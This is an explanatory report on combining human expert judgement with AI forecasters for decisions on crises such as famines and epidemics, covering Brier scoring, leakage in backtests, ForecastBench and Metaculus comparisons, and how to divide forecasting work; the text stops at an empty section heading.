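# Combining human expert judgement with AI in decisions on complex global problems

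## What is being combined and how forecasts are scored

Governments and international bodies must decide how to respond to famines, storms, epidemics, wars and economic crises before anyone knows how these will unfold. They have long relied on experts and statistical models, and they increasingly use artificial intelligence (AI) as well. A joint process is any procedure in which people and an AI system both contribute to the forecast. It produces decision support, which is analysis that informs the people responsible but leaves the decision to them. The hope is to achieve complementarity, which means that people and AI together do better than either does alone. This is a strict test, because a combination can easily improve on the weaker of the two and still do worse than the stronger.

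### Complex global problems

For a forecaster, a global problem is complex when many causes interact, few past cases resemble the present one, feedback comes late or never, and people disagree about what a good outcome would be. Famine has all of these features. Drought, food prices, fighting and blocked roads make one another worse, and if a warning brings in food aid and no famine follows, it is hard to tell whether the warning was right. In an epidemic, people change their behaviour when they hear the forecast, which alters the course of the disease, and a new pathogen has few precedents. A forecast also cannot settle how much schooling a country should give up for fewer infections. Wars often depend on the choices of a few leaders who have reasons to hide their plans.

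Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career studying the errors of intuition, and Gary Klein its successes among firefighters and nurses. They set out to map their disagreement and found that they mostly agreed. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, Kahneman and Klein (2009) concluded that skilled intuition requires an environment regular enough to offer valid cues, and enough opportunity to learn them. A nurse on a neonatal ward has both, since infants show early signs of infection and the nurse has seen many sick infants. They argued that long-range political forecasting lacks this regularity. They added that confidence is a poor guide to accuracy, because people feel sure when their information is consistent, even if it is scant and mostly redundant.

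Kahneman and Klein called long-range forecasting impossible, and asked readers to imagine the twentieth century if Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been born female. They may be right about the course of a century, but their argument applies much less to grain prices next quarter or a ceasefire next month. Predictability in social systems has some limit, but nobody yet knows where it lies, according to *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025), a paper on training language models to forecast.

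### Experts, statistical models and AI forecasters

Expert judgement is an estimate or interpretation by a person with relevant knowledge, rather than the output of a fixed rule. For example, an analyst might raise their estimate of the probability of a coup after learning that the president has dismissed the army chief. Experts can work with sparse and untidy information, but they cannot cover hundreds of questions at once, and they are inconsistent. In a 1970 study that Kahneman and Klein describe, the psychologist Lewis Goldberg fitted a simple formula to the diagnoses of each of 29 clinicians. On new cases, the formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they were modelled on, apparently because a formula gives the same answer to the same case every time.

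A statistical model computes a forecast from past data, and how useful it is depends on the question. *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (Benjamin, Morstatter and colleagues, 2023) describes SAGE, a platform that combined a crowd of human forecasters with automated models. About 45% of the questions had an obvious data series behind them, such as a country's interest rates, which the system could project forward from past values. For the rest, including elections and leaders' resignations, the team's models either covered very few questions or forecast poorly. Even a good series is of limited help when circumstances have changed in ways the past figures do not reflect.

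An AI forecaster is a system that researches a question and returns a probability. Today it is usually built around a language model, a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to produce text of its own. Older computer models, such as those that have forecast the weather for decades, each serve one narrow field. The newer systems read the news and interpret data on almost any subject, much as a human forecaster does but faster and more widely, as the Hindustan Times explained in *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026). They can therefore use evidence that does not fit in a spreadsheet. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a firm that wants to predict a property's value. A statistical model can easily use comparable sales, but it can't easily use a news report that the building next door has begun to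 tilt, even though this should clearly lower the price.

In the AI forecaster that Alur and colleagues built at the investment firm Bridgewater, for example, several copies of a language model research the same question independently. Each copy chooses its next search based on what the last one found, then produces a probability. A supervising model reads their reasoning, identifies disagreements, runs further searches to settle them and issues a single probability. Finally, a statistical correction moves that figure away from 50%, because language models tend to give forecasts too close to 50%: they may forecast 60% for an event with a true chance of 85%. The system uses several copies because single runs are unstable. One may miss a key article, and another may start from the wrong historical frequency. This instability makes an AI forecaster more like Goldberg's clinicians than his formulas,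 and averaging reduces it for both AI forecasters and clinicians.

### From Meehl to language models

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies comparing clinical prediction, in which a person weighs the facts of a case in their head, with statistical prediction, in which an equation or table combines them. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) reports that the statistical method did as well or better in every one. The paper also counts results from a later set of 136 studies. The formula was clearly more accurate in 64, the two were about equal in another 64, and the clinician was more accurate in 8, which had no obvious feature in common. In most of the studies the clinician had more information than the formula used. But the studies dealt with health and human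 behaviour, where cases such as patients, students and parolees are numerous and their outcomes are recorded. There are far fewer famines and wars to study, so these results are a strong reason to test experts on global problems against a simple rule, but a weaker reason to replace them with one.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock applied that kind of test to politics, collecting about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts and publishing the results in 2005. According to *About this Issue*, from Cato Unbound, the average expert was only slightly more accurate than random guessing and did slightly worse than simple rules that predicted more of the same. However, the experts had little reason to try hard. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) notes that the study promised them anonymity and had no public winners or losers.

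In 2011 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), a research agency of the US intelligence community, began sponsoring a tournament to find out how accurate forecasts could become. Five research teams competed to produce the most accurate probabilities on questions such as oil prices and changes of government. The Good Judgment Project, led by Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won. It recruited thousands of volunteers, trained them in probability, put them in teams and refined the way it averaged their answers. Each year it moved the top 2% into elite teams and called them superforecasters. The word now means a person with a record of top accuracy in forecasting tournaments, with or without professional credentials. The volunteers included a filmmaker, a retired pipe installer and a former ballroom dancer, according to *Superforecasters*, by the Association for Psychological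 Science. Tetlock and colleagues found that the superforecasters' accuracy did not slide back towards the average from one year to the next, although sceptics had expected their luck to run out.

Governments have continued to use the method. Britain runs a forecasting platform called Cosmic Bazaar, and the research organisation RAND's forecasting initiative advises the US government, as Martin notes in *Improving Geopolitical Forecasts with Bayesian Networks* (2026). IARPA followed its tournament with a Hybrid Forecasting Competition, in which 1,085 people forecast 398 questions over eight months. Some of them could see a statistical model's forecasts on 177 of the questions, while others could not, as Benjamin and colleagues report. Language models then began doing the research and reasoning as well, and by July 2026 several were statistically level with superforecasters on the main public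 test, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

### The stages of a joint process

A joint process has six stages: framing the question, gathering evidence, estimating, combining, reviewing and deciding.

Framing turns a general worry into a question specific enough for events to settle. "Will living costs in Kenya get out of hand?" is too vague. Benjamin and colleagues asked their forecasters for the price of gasoline in the Nairobi market in November 2019. They specified the data source that would decide the answer (the price tables of FEWS NET, a famine early warning network) and a schedule for consulting it. The forecast must be definite too. Tetlock and colleagues observe that "might happen" can mean anything from 10% to 90% depending on context. A forecaster who uses such words can never be plainly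 wrong. A yes-or-no question therefore calls for one probability, and a question about a quantity calls for a spread of probabilities over its possible values. However, making a question precise can also make it narrow. The price of gasoline in Nairobi is easy to look up, but it is only a small part of what a relief agency wants to know.

Experts gather evidence from colleagues, field reports and memory, while AI forecasters gather it mainly from searches. Thorough research matters a good deal for both. Dhawka, Wilson and Head (2026), in *Programming Prescience*, interviewed prizewinning builders of forecasting bots, one of whom attributed his advantage to research. For one question, his bot opened the relevant website, requested an image of the page, counted 29 dots on it and gave the answer 29 a 90% probability.

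Next, each party turns its evidence into a probability. The organiser has to decide in advance whether the experts will see the AI's probability before giving their own, because experts who have seen it can't go back to estimating without it.

Pooling means merging separately made forecasts into one by a stated rule. The rule can be a simple average, or it can give some forecasters more weight than others, as SAGE did for those with better records. *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which the forecast probability of a cut in US interest rates is 70% from a prediction market, where people bet on events, and 55% from a language model. Weighting the two equally gives 62.5%. Whether this improves on the market's figure depends on whether the model and the market tend to be wrong on different occasions, which only a record of past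 questions can show.

In review, people check the sources and reasoning behind the AI's forecast, and an expert may change the forecast before it goes out, which is called an override. An override can make a good forecast worse, but reviewers can also approve a bad one because of automation bias, the tendency to accept automated advice without enough checking.

A decision depends on the probability of an event and on how the harm from acting needlessly compares with the harm from waiting. People with different values may weigh those harms differently. A 30% chance of famine may justify shipping grain, while a 30% chance of a mild recession may not justify any action. Someone should score the forecast once the outcome is known, or people will have no better idea whom to believe in the next round.

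### Base rates, calibration and the Brier score

A base rate is how often events of a given kind have happened in the past. If 3 of the last 10 comparable droughts led to a food emergency, the base rate is 30%, and a forecaster with no other information should forecast 30%. Knowledge specific to the current drought justifies adjusting that figure. Deciding which past droughts are comparable takes judgement, and when there are few of them, the choice can change the base rate a lot. People also tend to ignore base rates, which Meehl partly blamed for clinicians' poor performance.

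Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them occur. In an early check of calibration, the meteorologist Glenn Brier sorted 85 rain forecasts by stated probability (*Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, 1950). When the forecaster had put the chance of rain at 80% or more, it rained only half the time. Such a forecaster is consistently overconfident and can correct for it.

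Forecasts can be well calibrated without being useful. If it rains on 30% of days, someone who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated, but doesn't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella that day. A good forecaster also has to distinguish wet days from dry ones, giving probabilities well above the 30% base rate for some days and well below it for others.

The Brier score reflects both qualities in one number. It is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

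Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (forecast − outcome)²

N is the number of forecasts and Σ means the sum over all of them. Suppose a forecaster gives 0.8 to one event and 0.3 to another, and only the first happens. The gaps between forecast and outcome are 0.2 and 0.3, their squares are 0.04 and 0.09, and the score is (0.04 + 0.09)/2 = 0.065. Lower scores are better, from 0 for a perfect record to 1 for complete certainty in the wrong answer every time. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens. Brier's own version adds up the squared gaps for "rain" and for "no rain", so it runs from 0 to 2, and halving a yes-or-no score on that scale makes it comparable with the scores here.

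Because the gaps are squared, a forecaster does best, on average, by stating what they really believe. Take someone who believes that an event has probability p but announces q. The score they should expect is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The last term does not depend on what they announce, and (q − p)² reaches its minimum of zero when q equals p. If they believe the probability is 70%, announcing 70% gives an expected score of 0.21, while announcing 100% gives a worse expected score of 0.30. Brier remarked that forecasters who try to beat the system by announcing only zeros and ones are deceiving themselves.

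One question is weak evidence of who forecasts better, because the same two forecasts can rank differently depending on the outcome. In the interest-rate example, if the cut comes, the market's 70% scores 0.09 and the model's 55% about 0.20, so the market does better. If the cut does not come, the market scores 0.49 and the model about 0.30, so the model does better.

A score also means little without a benchmark, and the natural one is the base rate. Brier gave an example of ten rain forecasts in which it rained on three of the ten occasions. The forecasts scored 0.095 on the 0-to-1 scale, while a constant forecast of 30% would have scored 0.21, so the forecaster clearly improved on the base rate. This comparison is essential for rare disasters. If a certain kind of famine occurs in one case out of twenty, an analyst who always says "0%" misses every famine but still scores 0.05, which is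 better than the 0.065 in the earlier example.

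## Testing how accurate the experts and the AI are

Before an agency combines its experts with an AI forecaster, it needs to know how accurate each is on the same questions. Tetlock's early study of political experts showed that reputation is a poor guide to an expert's accuracy. An AI forecaster's score on a public test may also not reflect its accuracy on the agency's own questions.

### What makes a comparison fair

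The safest test uses questions whose answers do not exist yet, so neither the experts nor the AI can look up or half-remember them. Each records probabilities, and someone scores them once the outcomes are known, but that may take months.

The experts and the AI must forecast from the same date, since a later forecaster has seen more news. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) measured how much this matters on ForecastBench, the main public test of AI forecasters. Across 3,175 questions from prediction markets, the market price on the day forecasts were due had a Brier score of 0.0767, where lower is better, while the price ten days earlier scored 0.0843. *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds) reports that superforecasters led the best AI forecasters by 0.017 on the same test in January 2026. The ten-day difference of 0.0076 is nearly half that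 lead.

If both sides answer the same questions, neither can gain from having had the easier ones. For each question, the organiser subtracts the AI's squared error from the expert's:

d = (expert's forecast − outcome)² − (AI's forecast − outcome)²

A positive average d means the AI was more accurate. The margin of error is roughly 2s/√N, where N is the number of questions and s is the standard deviation of d, which measures how much d varies from question to question. If s is 0.15, the margin with 100 questions is about 0.03, which is too wide to detect a lead of 0.017. Halving the margin takes four times as many questions.

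The formula assumes that the questions are independent, but often they are not. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) describe a forecaster in 2023 who must answer many questions about American politics in 2025. The forecaster could pick one presidential candidate and answer every question as though that candidate had won, with an equal chance of scoring very well or very badly. Twenty questions about one drought are linked in the same way, so together they provide closer to one question's worth of evidence about accuracy than twenty.

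Evaluators should also compare the accuracy of the experts and the AI with that of the base rate or a rule such as "no change since last month", since two equally accurate forecasters can both do no better than these simple methods.

### How backtests leak answers

Waiting to see whether forecasts come true is slow, so developers often run a backtest. They ask an AI to forecast past events as though it did not know what happened, and they score the forecasts immediately. This works only if the AI has no information from after the date the forecast is supposed to be made.

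Search engines are the most obvious way for later information to leak into a forecasting test. Google and DuckDuckGo both let users ask for pages from before a given date. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, tested these filters on about 390 questions from the forecasting platform Metaculus, using the day each question opened as the limit. For 71% of the questions on Google and 81% on DuckDuckGo, at least one page contained major information from after that day. At least one page revealed the answer for 41% of the questions on Google and 55% on DuckDuckGo. The team then had a language model forecast 93 questions, all chosen because they had an answer-revealing page. With clean pages it scored 0.242 (lower is better), hardly better than the 0.25 for always saying 50%. With the leaky pages it scored 0.108. The average effect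 over all questions would be smaller, since many had no answer-revealing page.

Some leaks came from pages that had changed over time. Editors had kept adding launches to a missile database first published in 2017, and a 2016 article about North Korean missiles had a sidebar with a headline about a launch in December 2023. A reader could infer from a timeline of conflict between the United States and Iran up to 2025 that no war had broken out, because the timeline did not mention one. Paleka and colleagues also warn that today's search engines may rank old pages by what became important later. When the researchers searched for "wuhan" and excluded everything after December 2018, the results prominently featured the city's Institute of Virology.

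The choice of questions can also reveal answers. In 2021 someone might have asked whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have reached that age in 2026, so a backtest run in 2025 could include the question only if she had already died, and the answer must be "no". Paleka and colleagues found that the answers to at least 3.8% of the questions in one published dataset, and at least 10% in another, could be deduced in this way.

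A model may also have memorised the outcomes it is asked to forecast. Developers publish a cutoff date for each model's training data, but it is only approximate. Researchers often compare a model's accuracy before and after the cutoff, and take a drop as evidence that it had memorised the earlier outcomes. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, tried this check on five leading models, using only questions that resolved at least 30 days after each model's cutoff. None of the models could have memorised an answer, yet four did better on the older of these questions and so failed the check. A model's training data is more informative about events close to its cutoff, which produces the same pattern as memorisation.

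Even a small leak can make a forecaster look considerably more accurate than it is. Suppose leaked information moves a forecast a fraction w of the way from its honest value to the true outcome. The forecast's distance from the outcome falls to (1 − w) of its original size, so its squared error falls to (1 − w)² of the original. If an honest forecast is 40% and the event happens, the squared error is 0.36. A leak that moves the forecast halfway, to 70%, cuts the error to 0.09, which is three quarters of the reduction that knowing the outcome would give. Zhang and Stadie conclude that nobody can measure leakage from a backtest's scores alone. An auditor needs an outside reference, such as a second model whose training ended before the events being forecast.

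Developers have built stricter backtests. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) posed 287 questions as of 1 July 2026. The AI forecasters could search an archive of some 20 million news pages captured before that day, plus live web pages that another model had screened for later information without seeing the question. The screening model withheld 16% of the web pages. Even careful filters miss some later information. An audit of 10,000 search results in *OracleProto* (2026) found later facts in 1.37% of those that had passed its filter. At that rate, a forecaster that reads 100 results per question would see more than one containing later facts on average, although those facts may be irrelevant to the question.

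On the 54 questions that had a market price, the leading AI forecasters in Wang and colleagues' test were about as accurate as the market. Across all the questions, the best one's squared error was only about 31% lower than that of a forecaster who always says 50%. On about a quarter of the questions, the AI forecasters did worse on average than that constant 50%. This is not necessarily a sign of poor forecasting, because even a perfectly calibrated forecaster who always says 75% would do worse than 50% a quarter of the time. More worryingly, the records of their research show that some AI forecasters preferred unofficial reports to newer official statements, and some applied correct evidence to the wrong case.

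Backtests, in which an AI forecasts past events, help developers improve a system, but they can't show whether it is better than an expert. Developers can give an AI a snapshot of the past and run it repeatedly, as the Hindustan Times notes. Experts already know how those events turned out, so a fair comparison has to use questions about the future.

### ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a forecasting benchmark with 500 questions in each round. Half are dataset questions, which a program generates from regularly updated data such as conflict records, economic statistics and share prices. The other half are market questions, which come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms and often concern one-off events. For these, forecasters see the market's price as it stood ten days before their forecasts are due. Developers may enter systems that use any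 tools. A new system joins the main leaderboard after 50 days, when enough of its questions have resolved.

The human forecasts date from July 2024, when 39 superforecasters answered one round of questions. The newest AI systems have answered none of those questions, so the institute adjusts scores for question difficulty. On market questions, it subtracts the market's squared error from the forecaster's, so a negative result means the forecaster beat the market. Dominus reports that on the 57 market questions that have resolved, the superforecasters' median forecast scored 0.0830 and the market scored 0.1003, for an adjusted score of −0.0173.

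In January 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute projected that AI would match superforecasters around November 2026, with a range from January 2026 to November 2027. In July, the institute announced that several systems already had. It tested each system against the superforecasters and reported a p-value, the probability of seeing a gap at least as large as the observed one if the two were equally accurate. Researchers usually treat a p-value below 0.05 as evidence of a real difference. The p-value was 0.41 for the system from the British startup Cassi, 0.16 and 0.15 for two systems from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. These figures do not prove equality, since a real gap can be too small for the test to detect. The institute called the results more consistent with parity than with an AI lead.

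AI was strongest on dataset questions, where 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary leaderboard. The institute gave more weight to the market questions, because they often require judgement about events with few precedents. Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters on these too, and was the first named system to do so. The institute planned a new superforecaster round for fall 2026, but had published no results from it by early December.

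### The Metaculus tournaments

Metaculus runs regular contests in which people and AI systems make new forecasts, including a seasonal Cup that anyone can enter. The Hindustan Times reported that AI systems took first, second and fifth place among hundreds of entrants in the Cup that ended on 5 September 2026. Questions included the price of Brent crude oil and the spread of a hantavirus outbreak beyond the passengers of a cruise ship. Jeffrey Liang, a man in Texas, built the winning system by himself in less than 150 hours.

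The Cup's human entrants are not necessarily the world's best, and its questions cover only about four months. A forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen wrote in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, published in Telling the Future, that such wins are more like exhibition results than strict head-to-head tests. The next Cup runs until 1 January 2027.

A second Metaculus series, now called FutureEval, is stricter. Ten of the platform's top forecasters, called Pros, answer the same questions as the AI systems, which can't see the Pros' forecasts. Metaculus combines the ten Pros into one team and the ten best AI systems into another. It picks the AI team using a separate set of questions, so a system can't earn a place through luck on the questions used to compare the teams. The table shows the results so far, from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026). A score of zero means the teams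 did equally well, and a negative score means the Pros did better.

| Season | AI team's score against the Pros | Statistically clear lead for the Pros |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The change between 2025 and 2026 is large, but the ranking of the two teams in 2026 is uncertain. In the spring contest, the teams were 1.25 points apart, and the margin of error over 99 questions was plus or minus 3.62 points. Metaculus would need more than 800 questions to reduce the margin of error to 1.25 points. In summer, the p-value for the Pros' lead was 0.935.

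People did better in the individual rankings. Nine of the ten Pros beat every AI system in spring, and four did in summer. The choice of AI matters too. When Wilson pooled all 274 systems that entered in summer, the result was 12.08 points behind the Pros. An agency that buys or builds an ordinary system can't assume it will match the winners.

### The dispute over the human baseline and market prices

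Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' forecasts, objected to the July announcement within days. Its response, *Not So Fast*, argued that ForecastBench compares steadily improving AI with a single set of human forecasts from 2024. The people who made them also worked largely alone and had little chance to update their forecasts, whereas superforecasters normally debate with one another and revise theirs as news comes in.

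The institute had already conceded that its comparison becomes less reliable with time. The difference in questions seems to matter little. When Dominus corrected for the mix of near-certain and uncertain market questions, the superforecasters' adjusted score changed only from −0.0173 to −0.0179. Metaculus's results are a better reply, because its Pros forecast in the same season as the AI and still finished about level with it in 2026. Good Judgment cited the Pros' large leads as support, which was fair for 2025, but the Pros had no such leads in the latest two seasons. Its point about teamwork is still valid, because ForecastBench has never tested superforecasters who could confer and update their forecasts.

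Readers of the leaderboard face a further trap. It shows a Brier Index, which converts a Brier score into a figure where 50 is what someone who always says 50% would get and 100 is perfect:

Brier Index = 100 × (1 − √Brier score)

In April 2026, superforecasters scored 80.3 on the index for market questions and the nearest AI scored 75.8, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*. By August the superforecasters had dropped to 75.6, although nobody had changed a forecast. The institute converts adjusted scores into the index using the average difficulty of all its market questions, and newer questions had raised that average. The index is therefore useful for ranking forecasters on one day but not for following them over time. On the adjusted scores, which do not drift this way, Cassi was slightly ahead of the superforecasters in August, at −0.0220 against −0.0173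 (lower is better).

Good Judgment's other main complaint was about copying, because a forecaster can do well on market questions by repeating the price it is shown. The institute had reported earlier that forecasts from OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices the model had been shown. A correlation of 1 would mean that the forecasts always rose and fell in exact proportion to the prices.

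Dominus then compared 527 ForecastBench entries with the market price. Of these, 442 were clearly less accurate than the price, and none was clearly more accurate after the analysis corrected for the number of tests. The correction was needed because, with so many tests, a couple of entries will look good by luck. Before it was applied, Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median did come out ahead. Other people had singled out both beforehand, which makes luck a less likely explanation. The test was harsh because it used the price on the day forecasts were due, which was ten days newer than the price given in the question. Even against the older price, 204 of the 273 entries on the leaderboard did no better than a forecaster who copied it.

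The institute also ran its own simple models with and without the price. Their median Brier Index was 51.5 without it, close to guessing, and 68.1 with it. Copying the price unchanged would have scored 70.93, so the models made a good forecast slightly worse.

Forecasts close to the market price are not proof of copying, because competent forecasters who read the same news should often agree. The superforecasters also saw the prices, and one wrote that the current price of 36% seemed about right. Consulting a market is also sensible. Cassi's system reviews its forecast whenever it differs a lot from the market price, and Bastani and colleagues report that this step improved its Brier score by nearly 0.01.

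AI systems can't copy market prices on most of an agency's questions, such as how many malaria cases one district of Mozambique will have, because those questions have no market. Evidence from tests without prices is therefore more useful to an agency, and it is fairly encouraging. Many AI systems appear to beat superforecasters on dataset questions, which have no market price. When Wang and colleagues blocked prediction-market sites, their best AI forecasters still matched the market, though on only 54 questions.

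An AI did less well in a Financial Times test that compared it with the market and superforecasters on US interest-rate decisions. According to Good Judgment, the AI only equalled the market, and its written reasoning showed that it had relied heavily on market-based trackers. Before the September 2025 rate cut, superforecasters held their forecast at 100% while the market stayed in the low 90s. They were right, but forecasting 100% instead of 93% improves the Brier score on a single question by only about 0.005.

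Good Judgment also argued that many of the questions are data look-ups. Even the market questions include whether Messi will score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo and whether July 2026 will be the warmest July on record. Half of ForecastBench's market questions have a price within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, which means that traders already think the outcome is almost certain. These features of the questions are a good reason to doubt that the scores show how accurate forecasts of coups and peace talks would be. The objection is weaker for an agency that mostly needs to know next month's maize price or cholera count, because those forecasts rely on looking up data well.

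### Questions that remain poorly tested

Policymakers often ask conditional questions, such as whether there will be riots in the capital within three months if the government ends its fuel subsidy. The blog Astral Codex Ten reported in November 2026 that the Forecasting Research Institute had tested AI on such questions about a year earlier and found it significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The experts the blog consulted expected gradual improvement but thought AI was still behind the best superforecasters. The institute is preparing a new test. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 461*, Cassi replied that it is confident in its conditional forecasts and already sells them to institutions. Those sales are evidence of demand, but the forecasts would have to be scored to show that the company's confidence is justified.

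Even an accurate conditional forecast may not show whether a policy causes an outcome. Suppose riots are more likely when a government ends its fuel subsidy. The cut may cause the riots, or governments may cut subsidies when they are running out of money, and the shortage may cause riots with or without the cut. A minister who treats the forecast as advice could make the wrong choice. One remedy is to forecast many combinations of circumstances and compare those that differ only in the policy. Ten yes-or-no circumstances produce 1,024 combinations, too many for a human team to forecast but not for an AI. According to Astral Codex Ten, at least one company tries something similar, but there are no known studies of how well it works.

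Causal forecasts are hard to score because history happens only once. The institute's researchers are addressing this with Freeciv, a computer game about building a civilisation. They can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what difference it makes over many runs. This gives them true answers to causal questions about the game, although a forecaster who understands the game may still misjudge a real economy.

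The problem with testing long-range forecasts is simpler. Researchers do not want to wait decades for results. One study has examined forecasts over twenty-five years, but it covers only human forecasters. Capable AI forecasters have not existed long enough for anyone to check even their five-year forecasts. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI company Mantic, told the Hindustan Times that he thinks human judgement still has an edge in forecasts that span years. Nobody has the data to show whether he is right.

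Good forecasters have done badly at predicting the progress of AI. In summer 2026 the top human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a short list of famous questions in mathematics, before the end of the year. AI had solved one by November. This may have been bad luck, since events given a 5% chance sometimes happen even when forecasters are well calibrated, and misses about AI tend to cluster because the same advances cause them. Another explanation is that the usual method of starting from a base rate and adjusting slightly fails when the pace of change is increasing. Researchers at the institute told Astral Codex Ten that instructing an AI forecaster to assume rapid progress does not help, because it raises all its estimates without working out what would follow. The human and AI forecasts of the Millennium Problem result were wrong in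 the same direction, so averaging them would not have corrected the error.

### A test for an agency's own questions

An agency can use the public tests to decide which AI systems are worth trying. The trial should use the agency's own questions, and it can be quite simple.

1. Staff write at least a hundred questions about events in the next few months, drawn from decisions that the agency really faces. Each question names the source that will settle it. The questions should cover many countries and crises, so that one surprise can't decide the result.

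2. On a single day, the experts and the AI forecast every question without seeing each other's answers. Staff keep a record of the AI's version, its sources and any market price that it found.

3. On the same day, someone writes down the base rate for each question, a "no change" forecast where that makes sense, and the market price if one exists.

4. Once the questions have resolved, staff compute each side's Brier score and the average difference between them, with its margin of error. They do this separately for data look-ups and for questions that call for judgement, because the better forecaster may not be the same for both.

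5. If the margin of error includes zero, the agency has not found a winner and should add another round. It should also repeat the test when the developer replaces the AI with a new version.

How long it takes to check a forecast depends on its subject. Most forecasts of a hurricane's track can be checked within days, while a famine projection may take months. An agency that wants to test conditional questions should write many more of them than it needs to score, because it can score only those whose condition comes true.

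## Dividing the work between people and AI

The best AI forecasters are now about as accurate overall as the best human ones, but the two are not equally good at every step. An AI can read a thousand clinic reports in an evening and still not know that one of the clinics has closed. An agency therefore has to divide the work between people and AI step by step.

### Four criteria

One way to divide the work is by where the relevant knowledge is kept. An AI can use written information it has access to, but not what a district officer heard by telephone yesterday unless someone types it in. An agency can widen that access by sharing its files. The British startup Mantic, for example, gives its AI paywalled specialist datasets, the Hindustan Times reported.

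The division of work also depends on how many past cases resemble the present one. If many do, an AI or a simple formula can count them. If few do, someone has to judge which differences matter. Experts are not necessarily the right people to do this, because they too have had little chance to learn from similar cases.

The agency should also ask whether anyone would notice a mistake in time. A wrong translation does little harm if a colleague checks it against the original that afternoon. But if the AI fails to find a report, its results won't show that the report is missing, so a second searcher should look too.

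Finally, some steps call for an estimate of fact and others for a choice between values. An AI may predict the number of cholera patients better than a minister can, but a good forecasting record doesn't give anyone the right to decide whether to protect a crowded city before a remote district.

### Choosing and wording the question

People should choose the question, because it depends on what they have to decide, but AI can do much of the wording. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) had AI agents draft 14,073 questions from 2,500 news articles and company forecasts. Other agents rejected any that looked ambiguous, trivial or impossible to check, and 1,499 remained after duplicates were removed. A human expert examined 100 of these and found that 3 had no usable answer. The team estimated a failure rate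 of about 4%, with a margin of error from 1% to 8%, compared with about 8% for questions on Metaculus. The AI's questions may therefore be no better than the human ones, but they are probably not much worse.

It is less clear whether the questions were worth asking. Outside forecasters accepted about 75% of 149 sampled questions, called 17% trivial or uninteresting, and rejected 8% as flawed. Nobody tested whether the answers would have helped anyone make a decision.

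AI is also useful for finding faults in questions people write. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) used AI experts to repeat a study in which human experts had estimated the ransom from a successful cyberattack. The briefing stated that 30% of victims pay and that the average payment among those who pay is $550,000. The organisers wanted this average, but their wording could also mean the average over all victims, which is about $165,000. The human experts understood the question as intended. In each of two panels of five AI experts, four started from the lower figure. When the researchers reworded the question, all ten started within 6% of $550,000.

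Without the AI panellists' reasoning, this would have looked like a disagreement about ransomware. One panel's written explanations did not mention the lower figure, which appeared only in the longer record of the models' reasoning. An agency can easily check for this problem before sending a question to experts. Staff can ask several AI models to restate the question and work through an example, then reword it if the answers differ.

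### Searching for evidence

AI can search documents faster and in more languages than people can, but it can't reach everything. In a study from November 2026, Dhawka and colleagues interviewed 15 people who had built 14 forecasting bots, with two people working as a team. All had won prizes in a tournament in fall 2025 or spring 2026. For up to an hour, the builders explained how their bot had handled one question, what had gone wrong and how they tested changes. The researchers sorted the answers into themes. The sample was small and entirely male, and it left out people whose bots had failed, so the study can identify common obstacles but not which techniques cause success.

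Several builders said that their bots could not get the best data. Some figures are in interactive dashboards, where a visitor has to click and set filters to see them. One builder wanted the price of plywood and considered the hardware chain Home Depot a sensible source, but its data were hard for a program to obtain. Bosse and colleagues similarly found in late 2025 that AI agents struggled with search forms and long PDF files.

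The agents also had trouble establishing that something had not happened. One question was whether the US Treasury would add at least five names linked to Venezuela to a sanctions list. The agents found no news of it and wrongly treated that as evidence that it had not happened. A person who can search the list itself should check questions like this. A lack of news is much better evidence that an event did not happen if everyone would have reported it, as they would an invasion.

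Some errors were hard to notice. One builder's software sometimes inserted the wrong text into the bot's instructions, but the bot still produced an answer that looked reasonable. Once their bots were running, most builders read the output only when a forecast seemed strange. An agency that does the same will miss errors that produce plausible forecasts, so it should also check some ordinary forecasts at random.

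Many builders were forecasters and tried to build their own methods into their bots, often with little benefit. One bot combined 54 predictions based on low, middle and high scenarios, and was among the less successful in the sample. The builder of one of the best bots said his elaborate additions usually made it worse. If this holds more widely, experts will help an AI more by giving it better sources than by prescribing forecasting methods.

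### Base rates and missing data

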